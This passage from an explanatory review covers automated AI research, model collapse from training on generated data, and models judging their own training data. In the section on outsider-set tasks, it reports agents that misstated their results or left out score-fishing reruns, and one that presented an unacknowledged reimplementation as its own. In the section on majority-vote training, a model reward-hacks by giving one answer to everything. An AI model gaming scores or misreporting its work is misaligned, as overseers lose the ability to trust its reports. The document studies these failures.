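Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared findings with one another, recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. If the two researchers worked ordinary 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours, so the result is poor evidence that an agent does better research than a human hour for hour. That may not matter to a company, which can run agents in parallel but can't easily hire ten times as many alignment researchers.

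People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The transfer problem is the most serious of these limits for the automated research loop. Small models take little compute, so agents can try many ideas on them, but the company needs methods that work on the large model it plans to release.

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had better results on transfer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about 30 minutes and repeated the process to improve scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods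 of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and the paper distinguishes them from alignment problems where flawed human judgment could let an agent's errors through.

### What happened when outsiders set the task

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could invent a technique. The test was built around a human-written paper that the models had never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

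GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. On a generous reading it reached 35%, but it seems to have done so by copying older methods, and its method slowed training considerably. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Both wrote in their logs that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up omitted the reruns. If a person has to check every claim an agent makes, the agent saves much less time.

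The comparison is harsh because SDPO is a published success, and most human researchers trying to invent a training method on the same budget would also fall short of it. A fairer test would give several human teams the same task and report their average result. But inventing the idea was only part of the difficulty, since newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reimplementation that it did not acknowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

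Kirgis and colleagues took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credits for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both results, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

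The agents understood the questions and started in much the same directions as the human researchers had. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program, failed in nearly all the same ways.

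Two papers are a tiny sample, and reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper may mark it down or prefer their own approach. But the reviewers' complaints here were specific enough that bias is unlikely to explain two outright rejections. Blind review has problems too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and advertise the one that gets in.

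AI models fell short in two autumn tests. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a November benchmark that gave agents 12 hours and powerful processors for each of 25 machine-learning research challenges. The agents had to design their own experiments and evaluation metrics, and all five models fell below the target. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of models on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, including graphic design and research planning. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt, AI failed every task.

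Agents seem to do best when many quick attempts at a known kind of method will eventually find a good one, and much worse when they have to recognise that a whole approach is failing and start again. A clear score to improve isn't enough for them to succeed, because they also had one in Epoch's invention test and did poorly.

### How much can partial automation speed things up?

Amdahl's law gives a rough way to connect these results to the overall pace. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes this many times faster:

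1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Once AI has sped up most of a project, giving it more of the remaining work can help more than making it even faster at what it already does. Suppose that coding and running experiments take up 80% of a project's time. If AI makes that part 10 times faster, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times faster. If AI makes it 52 times faster, the figure from Anthropic's speed test, the project goes only about 4.6 times faster, and speeding up that part further can never bring the total past 5. But if AI stays at 10 times faster and also takes over half of the remaining work at that speed, the project goes about 5.3 times faster.

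By the same formula, staff could report fourfold output while the company develops models only twice as fast. If their work takes up two-thirds of the time needed to produce a better model, and the rest is waiting that AI can't shorten, doing that work four times as fast halves the total time.

Much of the waiting is for computing power. An agent can write a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but each one needs processors to run on. OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. One reply is that agents can reduce the compute each experiment needs, as they do in the speed test. Another is that the limit hasn't appeared yet. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace at Anthropic from rising further. This is some evidence about the near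 future, but a company can run short of chips suddenly.

Other critics point to research taste, the ability to choose problems worth solving and to tell when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic accepts that people are still better at this. It replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well, and that taste may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. The first point is persuasive, and it is enough to support a large speed-up with people still in charge. The second is a prediction, and the rise from 51% to 64% on selected human missteps offers it only modest support. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at research taste.

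Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, expects "lossy" self-improvement, in which models help build better models but friction reduces the gain from each round. Good's original argument did not rule out such shrinking gains. Anthropic already reports one source of friction, human review of code. METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Lambert is right, because a lossy loop can also double the pace for a year or two before it levels off.

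### Forecasts

In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, who agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might come. Those at leading AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. Company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also work among people who expect fast progress. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews took place before most of the figures above existed.

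In a 2023 survey cited in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the combined answers of almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its research thresholds by the end of 2027.

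The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, went further on November 10, 2026. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Even if that estimate is right, it may be weak evidence about whether agents will learn to abandon a bad idea by next year.

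## Does training on self-generated data make models collapse?

Training on self-generated data can make models collapse. Collapse is inevitable in the simplest case, where each model trains only on the unfiltered output of the previous one and variety shrinks each round until almost none is left. No leading company has said that it trains this way. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains when models also keep training on human data, partly because they use the word "collapse" for different things.

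### A bell curve that shrinks

The simplest generative model is a bell curve, or normal distribution. It has a mean, which sets its centre, and a variance, which measures its spread. One round of the loop goes like this:

1. Draw *n* samples from the current curve.
2. Calculate the samples' average, and then their average squared distance from it.
3. Use those two numbers as the mean and variance of a new curve, and go back to step 1.

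Step 2 gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the curve that makes the samples most probable. (Pretraining a language model pursues the same goal with text.) The estimated variance tends to come out slightly too small, because the samples' average sits closer to those particular samples than the true mean does. In expectation, each round multiplies the variance by (1 − 1/*n*), so the share left after *t* rounds is

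(1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With *n* = 100, each round removes on average 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. A few runs that keep much more variance than the rest pull the average up, and the median run keeps only about 13% after 100 rounds.

The standard correction for the bias is to divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n* in step 2. This makes each estimate right on average, but the variance still tends to shrink over many rounds, because each round multiplies it by a random factor and equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise, for example, leaves 99% of the original. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. With the correction and *n* = 100, the median run has about 36% of its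 original variance after 100 rounds.

The centre of the curve also moves. In the uncorrected loop, the curve eventually shrinks to a point, which is typically as far from the true mean as a single random draw from the original curve would be.

How fast this happens depends on *n*. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the curve's spread vanishes after roughly *n* rounds. With a million samples, ten rounds would remove about 0.001% of the variance. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore repeats a judgment from earlier work that such shrinkage is too slow to matter much in practice. That seems right for the bell curve as a whole, but the edges of a distribution can disappear much sooner.

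### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a model produces 1,000 samples, and an event has a probability of 0.001 in each. On average the event appears once, but the chance that it never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a next model that estimates probabilities by counting and is trained only on those samples will give it a probability of zero, and under full replacement no later round can bring it back.

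An event ten times as common has only a 0.004% chance of vanishing in one round, but its frequency still changes randomly from round to round and may fall low enough for an unlucky draw to remove it. Geneticists call the same process drift. Suresh and colleagues found that the time a chain of models takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text. In the end only one item is left, and each item's chance of being that one equals its original share of the data.

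Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases *early* model collapse. In *late* collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. A company is much more likely to encounter early collapse, and might not notice it, because an average score barely changes when a model loses something that comes up one time in a thousand. Rare cases can still matter a good deal, since they include much of what a model has learned about small groups of people.

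A neural network handles missing cases better than a table of counts does, because it gives every possible token some probability and can partly reconstruct a missing case from similar ones. But it also makes errors unrelated to sample size, because its structure may not fit the data and its training is imperfect. These errors can also build up over rounds.

### The founding experiments

In their best-known experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small open language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token block of the training text and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

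The results are in *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after it. When later generations saw no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, so they had still learned something about Wikipedia, but much less than the first model. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor.

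The sample texts were worse than expected from those scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation-nine model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers suspected repeated phrases were the cause and penalised repetition, but perplexity then doubled.

The collapse was probably faster because the models wrote with *beam search*, which keeps several candidate continuations and ends with the most probable one. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that such methods over-represent common patterns even if the model is perfect. The experiment therefore cut off rare continuations by design, in addition to losing them by chance.

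Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues studied the same problem in image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024; first version 2023). Rice University's *Breaking MAD* describes the three loops they compared. In the fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on generated images. The synthetic augmentation loop adds a fixed set of real images, and the fresh data loop adds new real images every time. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the fresh data loop avoided degradation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* concludes that without enough fresh real data in each generation, either the quality or the diversity of the images declines.

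How people sample from the model partly determines which of the two declines. Many image generators have a setting that favours typical, good-looking pictures over varied ones. Shabgahi and colleagues explain that if this preference multiplies the spread of the output by a factor λ below 1, every round multiplies it by λ again. With λ = 0.9, only 35% of the spread is left after ten rounds, however many samples each round uses. With a large dataset, chance alone would take an enormous number of rounds to reduce the spread that much.

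### Replacing human data or adding to it

The main reply to these results, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), objected that earlier researchers had mostly discarded the old data each round, whereas on the internet new text is added to the old. Training sets have also grown. Meta trained successive versions of Llama on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens.

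Why this matters is easiest to see in linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from *d* inputs. It starts with *T* real examples whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². The fitted model then writes new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise added, and the next model learns from those. If each batch replaces the one before, the error of the *n*th model is

σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

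Each round adds as much error as the one before it, without limit. If the batches accumulate, the factor *n* becomes

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The reason is that the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data. Its noise shifts the estimate by 1/*n* as much, and squaring that gives 1/*n*².

The researchers turned to regression to explain what they had already seen in experiments. In the main experiments, they first trained language models with 9 to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained its successor from scratch. To check whether accumulating data helped only because it provided more text, they also trained models on purely synthetic data and increased the amount each round. The table gives results for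 the smallest model. Loss is the average penalty when predicting the next token.

| Training data for each new model | Regression error of the 100th model (first model = 1) | Loss of the 4th language model (first model = 1.82) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only, fixed amount | 100 | 2.39 |
| Latest model's output only, growing amount | 5.2 | 2.18 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.6 | 1.74 |

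With a fixed amount of replaced data, the loss reached 2.91 by the tenth model, which gave the correct next token about a third of the probability the first model gave it. The sampling method mattered even more. At a low *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose its likeliest tokens more often, the tenth model's loss was 9.85.

Keeping the old data makes a very large difference. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use a modest standard, counting collapse as avoided if the error stays bounded. In the regression, a model late in the accumulating chain is up to 64% worse than one trained on the real examples alone, and the synthetic data only does harm. In the stories experiment the loss did fall, but later models in the accumulating chain also took more training steps, so the improvement may come from the extra training and not from anything new in the generated stories.

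Results on other kinds of data were similar but less clear-cut. An image model trained on 200,000 photographs of faces eventually produced a single face when generated images replaced the photographs. When generated images were added to the photographs instead, the model's error still rose, but much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in broad features such as gender but almost never had glasses or accessories, although the model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

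The two camps also interpret one graph differently. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real images only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same results for the accumulating loop and saw the error level off.

### Can 1% of synthetic data spoil a model?

In October 2024, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), reported that as little as 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. What they mean by this is that adding more training data eventually stops helping. In their simplest case, also a linear regression, the error is approximately

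σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

where *n* is now the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic answers differs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term towards zero. The second term stays put, so it sets a floor under the error for as long as *p* does.

Because the synthetic share is squared, the floor with 1% synthetic data is 10,000 times lower than with 100%. Suppose there are 100 inputs and σ² and *c*² are both 1, which means rather poor synthetic data. With 1% synthetic data, the floor matches the ordinary sampling error only at a million training examples, compared with 10,000 examples at 10% and 400 at 50%. The 1% result is correct, but it is easy to read as much more alarming than the formula supports.

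The paper's definition of synthetic data is also very broad. It covers any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so human writing from the wrong field would qualify. The formula counts every departure from the real data as error, including solutions that are better than the typical human one.

Experiments support the general pattern. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on simple stories and found that even moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data. They expected the improvement to level off eventually, but didn't run the experiment far enough to show this. Their theory also predicts that poor synthetic data usually harms larger models more, except when the models have more parameters than training examples. Their results from training only on synthetic stories fit this prediction. The deepest models did best below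 about 10 billion tokens, and the smallest did better above 30 billion.

This is consistent with the result on accumulation, because an error can stay within bounds and also stop falling. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four uses of "collapse" in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of an earlier model's quirks. Dohmatob's plateau and Shumailov's loss of rare cases are two more. A chain of models that loses rare words while its average error holds steady has collapsed by Shumailov's definition but not by Gerstgrasser's. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) also objects to the conflicting definitions, and it criticises experiments for unrealistic settings such as purely synthetic data. Rylan Schaeffer, who worked on the accumulation study, wrote it with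 other colleagues. Anyone who says that collapse is inevitable, or that it's a myth, should say which definition they mean.

### How much real data is enough?

Later theoretical work has mostly examined the effect of a steady supply of new human data. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proved that without outside data, a chain of models that replaces its data every round ends up producing a single output. If a fixed share of each round's samples comes from outside, however small, the chain never settles on one output, and what it produces is right on average over the long run. Any single model is still noisier than one trained on real data alone, which Borkar calls "degeneration". Because a company releases one model at a time, accuracy averaged over the whole chain is of limited use to it.

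Other papers suggest that a small share of real data may not be enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) models the same sort of loop geometrically and concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that start from noise and remove it step by step. It finds that cutting this process short is enough to make successive models drift away from the real data, even when every round includes fresh real images. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability also depends on how good the first model was and how the size of the training set changes.

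*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026) gives the most precise condition so far for avoiding collapse. It studies the estimation of a bell curve in any number of dimensions, under conditions closer to those of the web. All data accumulates, each new batch mixes real and synthetic samples, and the model cannot tell them apart. The weight of each round's new real data in the whole pool is the real share of the new batch times the batch's share of all the data so far. The estimate converges on the truth if and only if the sum of these weights over all rounds is infinite.

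If all batches are the same size, the batch added in round *t* makes up about 1/*t* of the pool. With a fixed real share *r*, the sum is roughly

*r* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which grows without limit, so any fixed share is enough. The share can even fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly. A share of 1/ln *t* passes the test and a share of 1/√*t* fails it. By round 10,000, the first schedule still has about 11% real data in each batch and the second has 1%.

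Companies don't train 10,000 generations of models, so the speed of convergence matters more to them than the limit. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error in the curve's mean falls at the same rate as with purely real data. Above half, the error falls much more slowly. Halving the squared error normally takes twice as much data, but it takes 32 times as much when 90% of each batch is synthetic and about 10^15 times as much at 99%. In one simulation, a pool of a million samples that was 90% synthetic contained about 100,000 real ones, but the estimate of the mean was only about as accurate as one from 100 real samples. Being able to pick out the real samples would therefore make the estimate much more accurate.

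Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on small photographs. Whenever the new batches contained some real images, the generator did better in every later round than it had at the start. When they contained no real images, it never improved, although its errors stayed bounded. When most of each batch was synthetic, the generator eventually stopped improving, which the theory hadn't predicted. They suggest that their simple model and training method caused this, but nobody has shown that yet.

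### Copying, and some ways to slow the decline

If variance shrinks too slowly to explain why generated images get worse so quickly, there must be another cause. Shi and colleagues identified a change from generalising to memorising. They trained a chain of image generators, each only on the previous one's output, and measured how far each generated image was from the nearest training image. Early models made new images, but within several rounds the models could only copy their training images.

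The chain that started with 32,768 real photographs began copying later than those that started with fewer, and a chain that started with 1,024 copied from the first round. The number of training images stayed the same, but the images bunched into tight clusters, so each new set contained less information. The *entropy* of the training set, which measures this bunching, correlated closely with the copying (0.91). The clusters stayed spread across almost the whole original range, so variance, which measures overall spread, was a much poorer guide. Choosing a more varied subset of images for each round slowed the decline.

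Shabgahi and colleagues changed the training penalty instead. Language models tend to be unusually confident about text they wrote, so the researchers set the penalty to zero for any token to which the model already gives more than a chosen probability, such as 0.9. Training then concentrates on less predictable tokens. They tested this over six stages, as the share of human text fell from 100% to about 15%. They report that models could take 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. The threshold must be chosen carefully, because in their bell-curve version a setting of 0.85 delayed the collapse, but 0.80 could make the variance grow out of control.

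Someone who knows which rare group to protect can also try to forecast its loss. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) measured how a model responds to a single round of training and used that to calculate the risk of failure over six rounds. A failure meant that the most typical examples of a rare group fell below half their proper share. For nine of ten simple models, the forecast risk was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behaviour kept changing between rounds, it was off by 16.4 points.

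Their example with pictures of clothing shows that counting the images in a category can miss the loss of its most typical members. After six rounds, an automatic classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The training sets had only 128 examples, so the method is a long way from predicting what a commercial language model will forget.

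### Why frontier models have kept improving

Developers now routinely train models on model-written data, and the models have still improved quickly. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how to train a language model on synthetic data alone. These results are consistent with the theory of model collapse, because companies' training pipelines violate most of the assumptions that lead to the worst results.

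The most important of these is replacement. A company can keep its old human text and buy or collect more. The bell curve also takes about as many generations to shrink away as it has samples in each generation, and a company runs few generations on very large datasets.

A second difference is that companies select. The theories described so far mostly assume that a model's output goes straight back into training, mistakes included. In the programming loop, tests throw out the failures first. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) treats such a verifier and fresh real data as two forms of the same remedy, since both bring in something from outside the loop. (How well selection works when the judge is the model itself is a separate problem.)

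Synthetic data can also come from a stronger model, and the experiments on children's stories happened to include such data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories stories that were treated as real data, and another language model wrote the stories that Dohmatob and colleagues used. The first small model in each chain learned well from this machine-written text. Problems began when small models trained on their own unselected output.

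Finally, the theories measure how closely a model matches its original data, which often isn't what a company wants. For example, a model that solves equations the way the average web page does is not very useful. Training on correct solutions deliberately narrows the output, so some variety is lost. The drop in pass@k after reinforcement learning looks similar to collapse but milder. However, it results from selection, so adding more human text wouldn't necessarily fix it.

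Turgeman and Tirer mainly credit fresh real data with preventing collapse, since it keeps arriving even when nobody can separate it from synthetic data. This probably helps explain why pretraining on web text hasn't made models collapse. It can't fully explain the results in mathematics and code, where models have improved by practising on answers that a program can check. Outsiders can't say how much each factor contributes without figures for how much of the training data is model-written.

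Some of the danger carries over to real pipelines. Companies can't reliably recognise model-written text on the web. They often generate text at settings that favour likely tokens, which caused the fastest collapse in the experiments. A reinforcement-learning run also updates the model thousands of times on small batches, so the argument about few rounds and huge datasets doesn't apply to it.

Rising benchmark scores are good evidence against late collapse but weak evidence against early collapse, because most benchmarks test common skills rather than knowledge of things like an uncommon dialect or a minority view of a historical event. A company could check for early collapse by keeping a fixed set of rare human-written examples out of training and measuring every new version's loss on each kind separately. This test takes little compute, but it covers only the rare cases that somebody thought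 to include.

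## What happens when a model judges its own training data?

When a model selects its own training data, the selection helps only if the model can tell good outputs from bad ones. In experiments, models trained this way have often improved at first and then got worse. A short formula explains much of this pattern.

### Selection as reweighting

Suppose a model answers problem *x* with output *c* with probability *p*(*c*|*x*), and the judge accepts that output with probability *r*(*x*,*c*). The accepted outputs then have the distribution

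*q*(*c*|*x*) = *p*(*c*|*x*) *r*(*x*,*c*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the share of all outputs for that problem that the judge accepts. The next model learns to imitate *q*.

If 60% of the outputs are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then 54% of all outputs are right and accepted, and 12% are wrong and accepted. So 82% of the training data (54/66) is right. If the judge accepts 90% of both kinds, filtering leaves the share of right outputs at 60%.

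Only the ratio between the two acceptance rates matters. A judge that accepts 9% of right outputs and 3% of wrong ones also gives 82%, so a company can't tell from strictness alone whether its filter works. Hard problems need a much higher ratio. If only 2% of outputs are right, a judge that accepts 90% of right ones and 5% of wrong ones still produces training data that is 73% wrong.

A judge's small preferences also compound over rounds. Suppose 1% of outputs contain a trick, and the judge accepts 95% of those outputs and 90% of the rest. If each new model imitated the accepted outputs perfectly, the trick would appear in about 69% of outputs after 100 rounds.

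### Five rounds of models reviewing their own code

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested such a loop on four open coding models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters: SantaCoder, Qwen2.5-Coder, StarCoder2 and Code Llama. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them for 3,000 steps.

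The researchers compared five ways of reviewing programs. One had no filter. Two used external checks: one required the program to compile, and the other required it to be at least 50 tokens long without too much repetition. In the last two, the model wrote 20,000 programs and chose a quarter of them itself. In one, it picked the programs with the lowest perplexity (the ones it found most predictable). In the other, it picked those for which it most favoured the word "good" over "bad" when asked for a verdict.

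HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short Python problems with automatic tests. Before the loop began, the four models solved an average of 27.6% of HumanEval+ problems and 43.9% of MBPP+ problems, with one try at each. The table shows their average scores afterwards, in per cent.

| Review | HumanEval+, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | MBPP+, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
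| None | 17.5 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 24.9 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Must compile | 13.3 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 15.9 | 13.0 | 8.1 |
| Length and repetition | 14.3 | 10.8 | 8.7 | 19.4 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Own perplexity | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 16.0 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| Own good/bad verdict | 14.9 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 14.5 | 8.6 |

Under every regime, every model finished with lower scores than it started with on both HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. Qwen2.5-Coder fell furthest, from 37.2% to 4.3% on HumanEval+ without review. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 23.8% to under 1% regardless of the filter.

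According to the paper's abstract, models without review collapsed fastest, but the averages don't show this. Unreviewed models did best on both tests after one round and still led on MBPP+ after five. Three of the four models had their best final HumanEval+ score with the good/bad judge. These differences are small, though. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so when SantaCoder scored 2.5 points higher with the good/bad judge than with the compile check, the difference was four problems. The filters may have done poorly because selecting for something other than correctness makes the data less varied without making it more correct.

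The compile check preserved working code in a limited sense. In Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round, 89.8% of the programs the check accepted passed an execution test, compared with 33.4% without review and 32.0% under the self-judge. But this kind of test seems to count a program as passing even if it stops because it can't import a library. In a breakdown of 500 generated programs, about 12% ran without error under the compile check, compared with 4% to 6% without review.

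The good/bad judge always keeps exactly 25% of the programs in Song and colleagues' tables, so the tables don't support their description of it as a rubber stamp whose acceptance rate rises while correctness falls. The perplexity filter's acceptance rate did rise for SantaCoder, from 16.7% to 23.5%, while the MBPP+ score fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. The rate rose by a similar amount for Qwen2.5-Coder and hardly changed for StarCoder2. These increases are hard to interpret because the paper also says that this filter keeps a fixed quarter of the programs.

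### When a filter stops filtering

The theorem gives a condition under which self-judging is the same as no judging. Suppose that for each problem, the judge has the same probability, κ, of accepting practically anything the model is likely to write. Then *Z* also equals κ, the two cancel, and *q* equals *p*, so the next model gets the same distribution of training data as it would without a filter.

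The proof is short and correct, but it takes experiments to find out whether real judges ever meet this condition. A judge can also fail without meeting it. If a judge accepts right and wrong programs equally often but prefers one style of code, the share of correct programs stays the same, but the data still becomes less varied.

A second result covers the good case. Let ε be the largest gap between the AI judge's acceptance probability and an external reviewer's, over all possible programs, and let *z* be the smallest share of outputs that the external reviewer would accept on any problem. If ε is smaller than *z*, the two resulting training distributions differ by at most

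2ε / (*z* − ε)

on a scale where 2 means no overlap. With ε at 0.05 and *z* at 0.5, the bound is 0.22, so the AI judge is a decent substitute. If *z* falls to 0.06, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing. A judge that is good enough for easy problems may therefore be useless on the hard ones that a company most wants its next model to learn.

The study is good evidence that weak filters fail, but it provides little evidence about how self-judging compares with real tests or careful human review. No person reviewed any code, and neither external check ran the tests that would show whether a program solved its problem. The experiment was also limited to small models and plain fine-tuning, in which a model learns nothing from rejected programs. Each round's data replaced the previous round's, which is the harshest setting for collapse. In one further test, replacing 5% of the data with fresh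 verified examples didn't help either.

### Self-rewarding models

Earlier results were more encouraging. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 write several answers to each instruction and score its own answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the scoring prompt, which awards up to five points. The first point is for relevance, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully.

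The system then paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones, and training made the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a ranking of how well models follow instructions. It also got better at scoring answers, perhaps because scoring also requires following instructions.

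Three rounds are too few to show whether the gains last. AlpacaEval's grader is also a language model, so the two judges may favor the same kinds of answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics, where fluency doesn't make an answer correct.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. In the simplest case, a perfect training step squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 66%, 24% and 11%, so the most likely answer becomes more likely even if it is wrong.

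### Training on the majority answer

A model can also judge its answers by how often it repeats them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter maths model attempt each problem 32 times. They trained it without an answer key, giving each attempt a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 if it didn't.

On two of three sets of training problems, this worked about as well as reinforcement learning on the true answers, and it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it hadn't trained on. On the third set, about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at three-quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, then collapsed. The model wrote almost random text and gave nearly the same final answer to every problem. This is reward hacking, since a model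 that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Longer training on one of the easier sets also ended in collapse.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was asked two science questions, one about how to prepare a sugar solution and one about the top speed of a wheel. The model worked out the correct result for each in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer to both, and it received full reward both times.

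He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the mechanism with what amounts to the selection formula. Each idealised update multiplies the probability of the majority answer by a constant *k*, then rescales the probabilities. If the majority answer starts at 40% and *k* is 3, it reaches 67% after one update, 86% after two and 95% after three. The calculation is the same whether or not the answer is right. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a similar reward for confident answers. In 22 runs, training only strengthened the model's first preference, and in the other three it changed whether the model's answer was correct.

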